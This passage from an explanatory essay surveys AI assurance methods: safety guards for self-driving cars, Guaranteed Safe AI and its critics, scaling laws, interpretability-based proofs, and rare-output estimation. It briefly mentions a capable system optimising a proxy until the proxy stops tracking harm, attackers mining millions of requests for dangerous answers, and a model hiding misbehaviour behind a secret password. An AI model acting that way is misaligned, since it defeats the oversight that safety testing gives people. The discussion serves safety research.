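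The middle layer is more useful if it fails on different occasions from the main software. Designers can encourage this *diversity* by using different sensors, training data or network designs. They cannot multiply the two failure rates to find how often both will fail, because, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed, some cases are hard for everyone. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving taxi, which then dragged them several yards. They doubt that any developer's test set included such an event. However, the middle layer only has to reduce emergency stops to a tolerable level, which is a much easier claim to support than a guarantee of safety.

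Designers can also narrow the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system may operate. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing it into very small domains, each with its own guard. In city traffic the guard might use radar and hard braking, and on a motorway it might use cameras to look further ahead and slow down gently. The selector that switches between guards would probably need machine learning itself, but telling a motorway from a city street is easier than finding every pedestrian.

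Bloomfield and Rushby make a more ambitious suggestion, that the car use its local model to predict what its sensors will report next and correct the model when the prediction is wrong. If a vehicle ahead vanished, the system would detect a large prediction error and might infer that something undetected was blocking the view, such as a white lorry against a bright sky. It could then change lanes as a precaution. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this design, which resembles a leading theory of human perception, but they expect it to justify only modest confidence.

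None of these measures extends the braking guarantee to everything a city car might hit. The calculation covers only obstacles that the guard detects, and developers can only find out how many it misses by counting them, which has the usual limits of statistical testing. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) still urges developers to aim for the safe use of AI instead of safe AI.

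### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want numerical guarantees for AI systems much more general than a car. The seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They take their inspiration partly from bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, they report, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. (Better materials presumably helped too.)

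Their proposal has three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. It must cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* is a procedure that produces a proof, or at least a reliable upper limit on a probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

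The world model distinguishes this approach from the proofs about collision-avoidance networks, which relate a network's inputs only to its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs that relate inputs to outcomes, such as whether the two aircraft collide. Their approach does not depend on how developers made the AI or whether anyone understands it, because the verifier can check the AI's outputs one by one.

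A quantitative guarantee might then read: "According to this world model, the probability that the car injures a pedestrian in the next hour is at most one in a million." The limit on risk should ideally come from public deliberation, as it does for aircraft and nuclear plants. People who object to the guarantee could examine its assumptions, which would all be written down in the model and the specification.

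The world model may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe for *n* steps according to the model, then the probability that the system is safe in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, and the result is about 96.5 per cent. That leaves up to a 3.5 per cent chance of harm every hour, even with a perfect proof. To bring the chance down to aviation's one in a billion per hour, ε would have to be below about 3 in 100 trillion. Nobody could establish such a figure by comparing the model's predictions with events, because it would take too long, like the million years of testing that Butler and Finelli ruled out for flight software. The formula is pessimistic, since many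 errors in a model do no harm, but it shows that the final number can be no better than people's knowledge of how accurate the model is.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to include its own uncertainty. The verifier can average over several candidate models when there is enough evidence to assign probabilities. If there isn't, as with much human behaviour, the model can list possible behaviours, and the verifier must prove the system safe for each of them. The model of a pedestrian who might run in any direction works this way. It is easy to understand and almost certainly true, but it can make the system too cautious to use.

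They also propose a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens. If the two diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state, since a self-driving car, for example, cannot just switch itself off at speed. Another option is to verify the system only for a limited period and stop it at the end unless it passes verification again, so that the world model has to cover a shorter time.

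Engineers have written adequate models of the world by hand for some aircraft controllers, and scientists have done so for epidemics and particle physics. For more complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could write the model as a program that human experts then audit. A less reliable choice would be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and the most ambitious would be a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

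One of their eight example applications is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories buy it for medical research, but someone could also order material for a dangerous virus. The world model would describe how molecular structures relate to disease. The specification would require the system to reject sequences that people could use to make pathogens or toxic substances, and to accept those with beneficial uses. Before the manufacturer filled an order, an AI system would have to verify that the risk of a harmful application was below a cautious limit. The sequence corresponds to the proposed action in the braking example, and the model of biology corresponds to the stopping-distance formula.

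### What critics say is missing

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that biology has nothing like a stopping-distance formula. Dickson argued that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and the whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likened the request to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

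Even a perfect theory can't predict what a system will do without information about its current state. The braking guard needs the car's speed and the distance ahead, and a simulation of a body would need the state of its cells. In 2024, Google scientists published a map of about one-millionth of a human brain, which took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up more than a billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They suggest inferring those facts from data and allowing cautiously for the remaining uncertainty, but do not work out how.

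Dickson thought society was even harder to model. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer may post it anywhere, so a modeller could not tell whose minds to include. A specification that prohibited false statements would not be enough either, since a genuine photograph can be very misleading in the wrong context.

Finally, Dickson pointed out how little the existing proofs about machines in the physical world cover. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which guaranteed that the software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. But by one estimate Dickson cited, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission, and the proof did not cover the rest.

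Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that testing avoids assumptions, but it does not provide the missing biological knowledge. They also argued that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That inference seems hasty, because an attacker needs to understand only one route to harm, whereas a verifier has to rule out all of them.

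Steve Omohundro, one of the seventeen authors, also replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people can prove things about a system without simulating it. For example, the total energy of a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring stays constant, so the weight can never move beyond a certain distance. The braking proof likewise covers every possible sequence of commands without running through any of them. Dickson was therefore wrong to treat a complete simulation as the only way to make a precise prediction. But somebody still has to find a suitable quantity, like the weight's energy or the car's remaining room to stop. Nobody has found one for a virus in a human body, and another commenter doubted that one exists for a large neural network.

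Omohundro's more persuasive reply made a smaller claim. Biological laboratories already have committees that must approve risky work. A DNA synthesis machine could be built to make only sequences that carry a cryptographic signature from such a committee, and to delete its keys if anyone tampered with it. Engineers would then have to prove only that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence. That proof would concern software and electronics, and would require no theory of disease. If the committee could not tell whether a sequence was dangerous, it would not sign.

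Another defender accused Dickson of attacking a much broader claim than the proposals make, since Dalrymple and colleagues also mention machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. The complaint is only partly fair, because Dickson's objections do apply to their DNA example, which asks an AI system to verify that the risk of harmful uses is low for any given sequence. The machine that only checks signatures avoids those objections, but a committee then has to decide which sequences are harmful, and the proof does not help it decide. Engineers would also have to make sure that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, which Dickson expected to require repeated physical inspections.

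Omohundro also wrote that people already build bridges with confidence by following design rules, and that a proof assistant could certify that an AI's bridge design follows the same rules. A commenter replied that these rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably comply with every rule and still build in a weakness. Omohundro agreed that today's practices would not withstand powerful adversaries, and proposed proofs that cover every action open to a specified class of attacker. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a related danger. A measurable stand-in for harm may track real harm well in normal use, but it can stop doing so once a capable system starts to optimise for it.

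Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative" in their discussion of *fault avoidance*, the strategy of building a component so well that it has no faults. They consider this strategy infeasible for AI. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a verifier that checks each output before anyone acts on it, which is a kind of guard and not quite fault avoidance. But the judgement still seems right for the broader applications. Bloomfield and Rushby already consider a car's local model too unreliable for strong assurance, and a model of disease or public opinion would be far less reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby also name explicit, checkable world models as a long-term goal for language models, so the two groups agree on more than the word "speculative" suggests.

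### Research since 2024

The largest project to grow out of these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body. It will run until the end of 2027. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper. He originally planned to show that AI could control physical systems, such as electricity grids, under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs in this way.

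In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that ARIA would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, because Dalrymple now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire the necessary skills soon. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Smaller physical projects that had already begun, including one on the supply of medicines, will run to their scheduled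 end.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, and does not suggest that world models have failed. But it has moved towards problems where the model is easiest to get right, because a program's surroundings are largely other programs, which people can know exactly. There is also a precedent, since software that included the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. The move to software means the programme will provide less evidence than its founders intended about guarantees for machines in the physical world.

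Ammann's revised plan still describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup. It relies heavily on *certificates*, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For the braking car, the certificate is the gap minus the stopping distance, and anyone can check that the guard never lets this number fall below zero. For a power grid controlled by a neural network, nobody could write a suitable formula by hand, but a second network might learn one, and a small, trusted program could then check it. The check would establish that the modelled grid stays stable, but whether the real grid does would depend on how accurate the model is.

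Some researchers want the AI system to learn the world model too. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for this and gives the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. The specification is that the robot must eventually deliver the package and never collide with anyone. As the robot moves around, it learns a simplified model of the warehouse, and a verifier repeatedly checks the robot's plans against that model. Suppose the robot has learned the main corridor well and then discovers a shortcut. The model may predict that the shortcut is safe only because the robot has never been there when a forklift was passing. Delgrange proposes that the system estimate how reliable the model is in each area, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified.

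Present methods cannot reliably calculate safety from a model of the world. Some require an accurate model of the dangers in advance, and others do not scale to large environments. Existing estimates of a learned model's error often assume that a robot has already explored everywhere, or that it will keep visiting the same places, which it stops doing once it learns a new route. One method keeps a set of models consistent with the data and accepts a new plan only if it is an improvement under all of them, but this needs a lot of data and has worked mainly in small, simple settings.

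For unfamiliar situations, such as a blocked corridor, Delgrange suggests that a language model could write a new world model as a short program. A verifier would check the program against the specification and return any counterexample, which the language model would use to correct the program. AI now writes proofs in a similar way, but here the verifier cannot check the program against the actual warehouse. If the language model leaves the forklift trucks out of its program, the verifier may find no collisions, and the mistake will be discovered only when the robot encounters a truck.

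## The view that laws of training will predict AI models

Some researchers are looking for laws about how networks learn, which would let developers forecast some properties of an AI model before they train it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that pieces of such a theory already exist, and they propose calling it *learning mechanics*. If they are right, developers could eventually have the kind of knowledge about networks that engineers have about steel.

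One reason for their optimism is that developers know the network's structure, its training data, the error it is supposed to reduce and the rule for reducing it. The usual rule, *gradient descent*, repeatedly moves each of the network's numbers a little in the direction that lowers the error. A setting called the *learning rate* controls how far they move. Researchers can also record every number at every step, whereas biologists cannot record a brain in such detail. Prediction is still difficult because billions of these numbers affect each other.

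### Five lines of evidence

The fourteen authors start with simplified networks whose training equations have exact solutions. In a *deep linear network*, each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, so it multiplies its input by the product of the weights, *u*. Suppose the correct multiplier is *s* and the two weights start out small and equal. If the steps are very small, gradient descent on half the squared error changes *u* at the rate 2*u*(*s* − *u*). Starting from 0.001, *u* gets halfway to *s* after 1.04 units of time if *s* is 4, but needs 3.45 if *s* is 1. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that training a large linear network can split into many independent problems like this one, so the network learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Ordinary networks often learn simple patterns first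 too.

Another approach is to imagine that a network is infinitely wide, much as physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many molecules and then apply it to real tanks. Theorists found that such networks train in one of two ways, depending on how strongly the design scales the output. Small networks behave similarly. In one experiment, a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons turned towards the directions that the three neurons used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell.

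Training also follows some simple empirical laws. In experiments with three network designs, the greatest curvature of the error rose during training until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered at or just above that value. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature *c*, one step takes the network from a distance *x* from the bottom to a distance (1 − η*c*)*x*. If *c* is above 2/η, each step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. At a learning rate of 0.02, for example, the limit is 100, and a curvature of 110 multiplies the distance by −1.2 at every step. Theorists can explain why the curvature stops rising there, but they can't explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

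Theories of training settings have been more useful in practice. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider, so a rate that works for a small model is too high for a large one. An analysis of very wide networks showed how to rescale the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can then search for it on small, cheap models.

Finally, some behaviour recurs across very different systems. When researchers gave the same random noise to image generators with different internal designs, they got nearly identical pictures. Networks trained for different tasks also often represent their inputs in similar ways, although how similar they appear depends on the measure researchers use.

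These results show that training has regularities that people can find and sometimes derive. The systems studied vary in how closely they resemble a modern chatbot, and none of the results is about harm.

### Objections to the programme

Researchers have sought a theory of learning for decades. Simon and colleagues argue that the search could succeed now because many of the regularities appeared only when networks became large, far more people now work on the subject, and other sciences also took decades. They concede that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off, but point out that partial theories, such as those about the learning rate, are already useful.

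Others object that equations about weights are too detailed to describe a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Proponents of learning mechanics compare it to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities and goals to psychology, and they expect all three to be necessary. This answer is reasonable, but physics has never been enough to predict what a particular person will do.

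A further objection is that networks get their behaviour from data, so people need a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues want theories of both training and data. A commenter on *Quick paper review*, a discussion of their paper, thought the theory of data was not yet advanced enough to yield easily falsifiable claims. Writing Ruby code obviously resembles writing Python code more than it resembles designing a jet turbine, but it is unclear how anyone could derive this from the mathematics of the three tasks.

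The last objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. The authors answer that theory is already useful, that people will probably work alongside AI for a while, and that human oversight of AI will need a theory humans can understand. The reviewer in *Quick paper review* found this their weakest reply, mainly because of doubts about how useful the present work is.

### A scaling law worked through

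The best-known regularity is the scaling law, which forecasts a language model's *loss*, its average error in predicting text. Developers calculate loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next word, then averaging over the whole text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14 per cent.

A simple scaling law is

L = E + A/N^a

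where L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. E is a floor that remains however large the model becomes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and *a* are constants that the forecaster estimates from small models. (A fuller version has another term for the amount of training data.) Suppose a developer trains three small models and gets the first three losses in this table:

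| Parameters | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.40 | |
| 100 million | 2.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 billion | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 billion | 2.00 (forecast) | 0.20 |
| 100 billion | 1.90 (forecast) | 0.10 |

The second improvement is half the first, so 10^a is 2 and *a* is about 0.301. If the improvements keep halving, the remaining ones add up to 0.4 (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 and so on), so E is 1.8. A is then about 205, and the formula gives a loss of 2.00 for a model with 10 billion parameters.

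A small measurement error changes the forecast more for larger models. If the developer had measured 2.62 for the middle model instead of 2.60, the forecast would fall by 0.03 at 10 billion parameters and by 0.05 at 100 billion, and the estimated floor would fall by 0.09. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that a change in the training method or the data can change the curve itself.

Leaving out the floor causes a larger error. A forecaster who saw the loss drop from 2.60 to 2.20 and assumed it would keep falling by the same percentage would predict 1.86 for the next model instead of 2.00. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a formula without a floor underestimated the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.5. Including a floor reduced the average forecasting error on a text-completion test from about 22 per cent to 6 per cent for one series of models and to 10 per cent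 for another.

Researchers can also miss the law if they train their small models poorly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no law, but with 256 they got an accurate one. They then compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network to a manageable size. One design scaled better over the sizes they tested. The fitted curves implied that the other would eventually overtake it if each design had its own floor, but not if both shared one. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right.

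### Forecasts and what they leave out

Some forecasts of this kind have been very accurate. The Marin project, which develops AI models in the open, published a forecast in advance of the final loss of the largest model in its Delphi series. That model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for a smaller model in the series. The forecast was right to within 0.2 per cent and took 1/300 of the computing used in the training run.

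The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a law for networks that analyse particle collisions. Physicists fitted it to 136 combinations of model size and computing budget, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much computing as any of those. The law's forecasts for those five were off by 0.26 per cent on average and 0.66 per cent at most.

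Engineers make this sort of prediction about beams, but here the exponent *a* has to be measured, because no existing theory can reliably derive it from the data and the network's design. A scaling law is therefore like a table of steel strengths from before anyone knew about atoms. It is still a good basis for a forecast, as long as the new model is built the same way as the old ones.

But a developer can forecast a model's loss accurately without forecasting whether the model is safe. Suppose one word in a million of the test text belongs to instructions for making a weapon, and the next model's loss on those words is lower by 3, which makes each of them about 20 times as probable. The overall loss falls by only 0.000003. A forecast of 2.00 that is accurate to 0.2 per cent can be off by 0.004, over a thousand times that change, so the developer could predict the loss almost perfectly and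 not notice that the model had learned the instructions.

Even a precise figure for those words would show only what the model can predict, not how often it will give such instructions to a user. How often it does so depends heavily on later training, in which developers teach a model to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. The Delphi models had no such training, so their scaling law does not cover its effects.

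### Where forecasts of abilities fail

Developers often want to know whether their next model will have a particular ability, such as breaking into a computer network. They usually try to forecast abilities from the loss, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed an earlier study of 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39 per cent. In the other 28, performance rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, had no trend, or got worse as the loss improved.

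A model's performance on a task can jump suddenly even if nothing changes suddenly inside the network. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes it in 11 per cent of attempts, and one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes it in 60 per cent. Someone who tested only the weakest model would see almost no successes to extrapolate from.

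Marin found something similar in its smaller models. Their scores on standard tests stayed near chance, but the probabilities they gave to the right answers improved smoothly. The project therefore forecasts those probabilities first and then converts them into scores, using a curve fitted to other developers' models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, 2026) also reports a scaling law for test accuracy, which gave forecasts for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger, much less than the factor of 300 for Delphi's loss.

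The trends also depend on seemingly minor details. On a set of questions called CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in one study but followed a clean law in another, which differed in such things as the number of answer choices. In their 2025 analysis, Lourie and colleagues also compared two collections of training text. The collection that seemed to produce better models on a question-answering test changed with the text they used to measure the loss. They suggest that better methods may eventually remove some of these difficulties.

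In the 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues relied on the more encouraging fact that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design, as long as they learned from the same data. This helps a researcher compare two network designs, but it helps much less with a new commercial model whose developer has changed the data.

One response is to replace simple formulas with a neural network. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained one on the records of publicly available models and used it to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it worked on families of models absent from its training data. But nobody fully understands how the network produces its forecasts, so they give little reason to expect that a model unlike the earlier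 ones will follow the same pattern.

### Ability profiles

Knowing that a model got 80 per cent of a mathematics test right is little help in predicting whether it will solve the next problem. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict success on individual questions by measuring the demands of each question and the abilities of each model.

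They wrote rules for rating a question on 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes to answer. GPT-4o, an AI model, used the rules to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 published benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

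The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. The largest Llama model they tested had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. A model's abilities on the 18 scales make up its profile. A model with a logical reasoning ability of 2 will probably fail a question that requires level 4, and its profile indicates why. Adding harder questions to the test would lower the model's score but should leave its abilities roughly unchanged.

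Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each model to forecast which questions it would answer correctly, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They then took pairs of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, and counted how often the predictor had given the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The average scores, with more weight on the stronger models, were 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks, and 0.75 for new benchmarks. On unfamiliar material, the predictors did better than a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to make the same forecasts from the text of the question.

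The predictor's probabilities were quite accurate even on new benchmarks, differing from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average. Over a thousand questions, its forecast of the total number of correct answers would typically be off by no more than about 40. But if it had to pick which of two questions the model would fail, it would be wrong a quarter of the time. The predictor is therefore accurate enough for an employer deciding whether to use a model for a large batch of routine work, but not for a hospital deciding whether to trust one particular answer.

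The drop on new benchmarks was greatest for models that reason at length before answering, which include the strongest models in the study. The questions were all text, few were hard enough to challenge those models, and none required a model to act over a long period. The 18 scales measure ability and not the tendency to cause harm, though Zhou and colleagues say that others could add scales for traits that affect safety.

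A different team later used 16 of the scales to choose small, varied samples of questions to represent whole benchmarks (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025, *Scales++*). With 0.25 per cent of the questions on one leaderboard, they predicted models' full scores with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions, a 2 per cent sample gave an error of 2.9 points. These results support the idea that the ratings capture something real about the questions, though the study did not repeat the test of predicting success on unfamiliar tasks.

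### Averages and worst cases

Simon and colleagues write that learning mechanics puts accurate predictions of the average case ahead of guaranteed limits on the worst case. This is a sensible way to build a science but awkward for safety, because a system that is harmless on average can still cause a catastrophe.

Suppose two batches of steel have the same average strength, 290 megapascals, but standard deviations of 10 and 20. If the strengths follow a bell curve, about 3 pieces in 100,000 from the first batch are weaker than 250 megapascals, compared with more than 2 in 100 from the second. An engineer who knew only the average could not tell the batches apart. Scaling laws for AI models have a similar problem. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that the clean trends in these laws average over different groups of text and conceal the gaps between them.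 They trained 255 models to study how such gaps change with scale, which is a step towards a law that predicts the spread as well as the average.

Defenders of the theory can reply that other sciences have made engineering safer by studying averages. The gas law predicts the pressure in a tank well enough for engineers to keep it from bursting, without describing any single molecule. The comparison is limited because a tank bursts from the combined force of an enormous number of molecules, whereas a single answer from a chatbot can do harm.

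Simon and colleagues have a better analogy in the flow of water through a pipe. Engineers can predict whether the flow will be turbulent, even though nobody can calculate the path of every swirl. They multiply the water's speed by the pipe's diameter and divide by a measure of how thick the liquid is. For water moving at 1 metre per second through a 2-centimetre pipe, the result is about 20,000, and the flow is normally turbulent. At 5 centimetres per second it is about 1,000, and the flow is smooth. Engineers can therefore keep the flow smooth without understanding turbulence in detail. A theory of training might likewise identify conditions under which some dangerous behaviour does not develop, but nobody has yet found a comparable number for any kind of harm.

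A failure rate is also an average. If every dangerous answer counts as 1 and every other answer as 0, the average over the operational profile is the rate of dangerous answers. Average-case theory could in principle predict this rate, and a good prediction would be very useful to a safety engineer. But present laws predict a different average, and they are far too imprecise to predict a rate of one in a million.

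Even a perfect forecast of a model's failure rate would not show that the model is safe from attackers. If one request in a million produces a dangerous answer, ordinary users may seldom see one, but an attacker who can send millions of requests automatically will probably find several, and can then repeat the requests that worked. Protecting against that attacker requires a limit that holds for every request. A proof or a reliable guard might provide such a limit, but learning mechanics is not intended to.

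Simon and colleagues want their theory to provide rigorous foundations for AI safety work. They argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory could identify which quantities matter. They also hope to help researchers who study the mechanisms inside trained networks. These researchers often assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. A theory of training could show when this assumption holds.

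## The view that AI models can be explained from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability usually starts with a network that has finished training, whereas learning mechanics studies how networks train. A trained network has no design document, but researchers can read every weight, record every neuron's activity on any input, and change a part and run the network again. If they could work out what each part does, their explanation could serve as a design document does for ordinary software. Bloomfield and Rushby would not estimate the chance that a learned component is fault-free because nobody could explain why it works, and a good enough explanation would remove that obstacle.

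To get a prediction from an explanation, researchers first identify a mechanism inside the network, then work out what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried. Finally, they switch the mechanism off or alter it and see whether the network's behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

Researchers need the intervention because convincing explanations are easy to produce. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs.

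### The largest of four numbers

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92 per cent of the about 16.8 million possible sequences.

Each network had a single layer of *attention*, the part of a transformer that determines how much each item in the input contributes to the output. The researchers found that each number got about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that was one smaller. The network then copied the numbers to its output in proportion to their attention, and the number copied most strongly became the answer.

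This is enough to predict the answer to a sequence that nobody has tried. Given 12, 37, 40 and 22, the network should give about 41 times as much attention to 40 as to 37, so 40 gets nearly 98 per cent of the total and the network should answer 40. The split is much closer for 39, 39, 39 and 40, where the three 39s together get 47 per cent and the 40 gets 53 per cent. The network should still answer 40 if it copies both numbers equally well.

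The explanation also helps predict where the network may fail. The copying step was reliable only for numbers above about 6, so if the largest number in a sequence is 6 or less, the network may attend to the right number and still output a different one. Of the 16.8 million sequences, 2,401 (7⁴) fall into this category.

According to the explanation, the order of the numbers should not matter. To check this, Gross and colleagues set the part of the attention calculation that depends on position to zero. Average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent, whereas it would have fallen a lot if the network had relied on the order.

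### Turning an explanation into a proof

For a network this small, someone can prove its exact accuracy by running it on every possible sequence, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. But each additional number in the input multiplies the number of sequences by 64. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for *compact proofs*, which guarantee a minimum accuracy and use an explanation of the network to avoid most of this computation.

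One such proof relies on attention producing a weighted average. Roughly speaking, if the network picks 50 from the sequence 12, 12, 50, 40 and from 31, 31, 50, 40, it must also pick 50 from 12, 31, 50, 40, because a mix of 12 and 31 can't push it further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two does alone. The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs also used the discovery that attention grows steadily with the size of the number.

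| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the growth of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Better understanding made the proofs shorter, but the guarantees were weaker wherever the explanation was only approximately true. The last two rows differ because the better proof uses the fact that some parts of the network barely vary with one of their inputs. Proofs of the same kind also usually guaranteed more when the explanation fitted the particular network better, with one simple pattern dominating the attention calculation more completely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to grade explanations, since a vague or false one will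 not yield a proof that is both short and informative.

These proofs assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most damage, so a gap in the explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. This assumption also makes the method hard to scale. If each of 50 layers could magnify an error by at most 10 per cent, the error could grow 117-fold in the worst case, although in a real network many of the small errors would probably cancel out. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with only one layer. When they simplified each of the four tables of numbers behind the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

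### Estimating outputs too rare to see

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, has pursued this idea for outputs so rare that a tester would be unlikely to see them.

ARC's first experiments used small language models with one, two or four layers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed these models random text and estimated how often a particular token would be the top prediction. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only the equivalent of 65,536 runs, so simple counting would almost always give zero.

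In *importance sampling*, the tester looks for inputs that make the rare output likely, then corrects for having favoured them. If a phrase occurs in one input in a thousand and the tester puts it in half of them, each of those cases counts as only 1/500 of a case. The other approach extrapolates from the network's internal activity. ARC's main version splits the internal state just before the output into two parts, then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every other run. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the method assumes the two parts vary independently.

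Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat simple counting, and importance sampling was generally more accurate. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output. If a model misbehaves only when it reads a secret password, the search will probably not find the password and the estimate will be zero.

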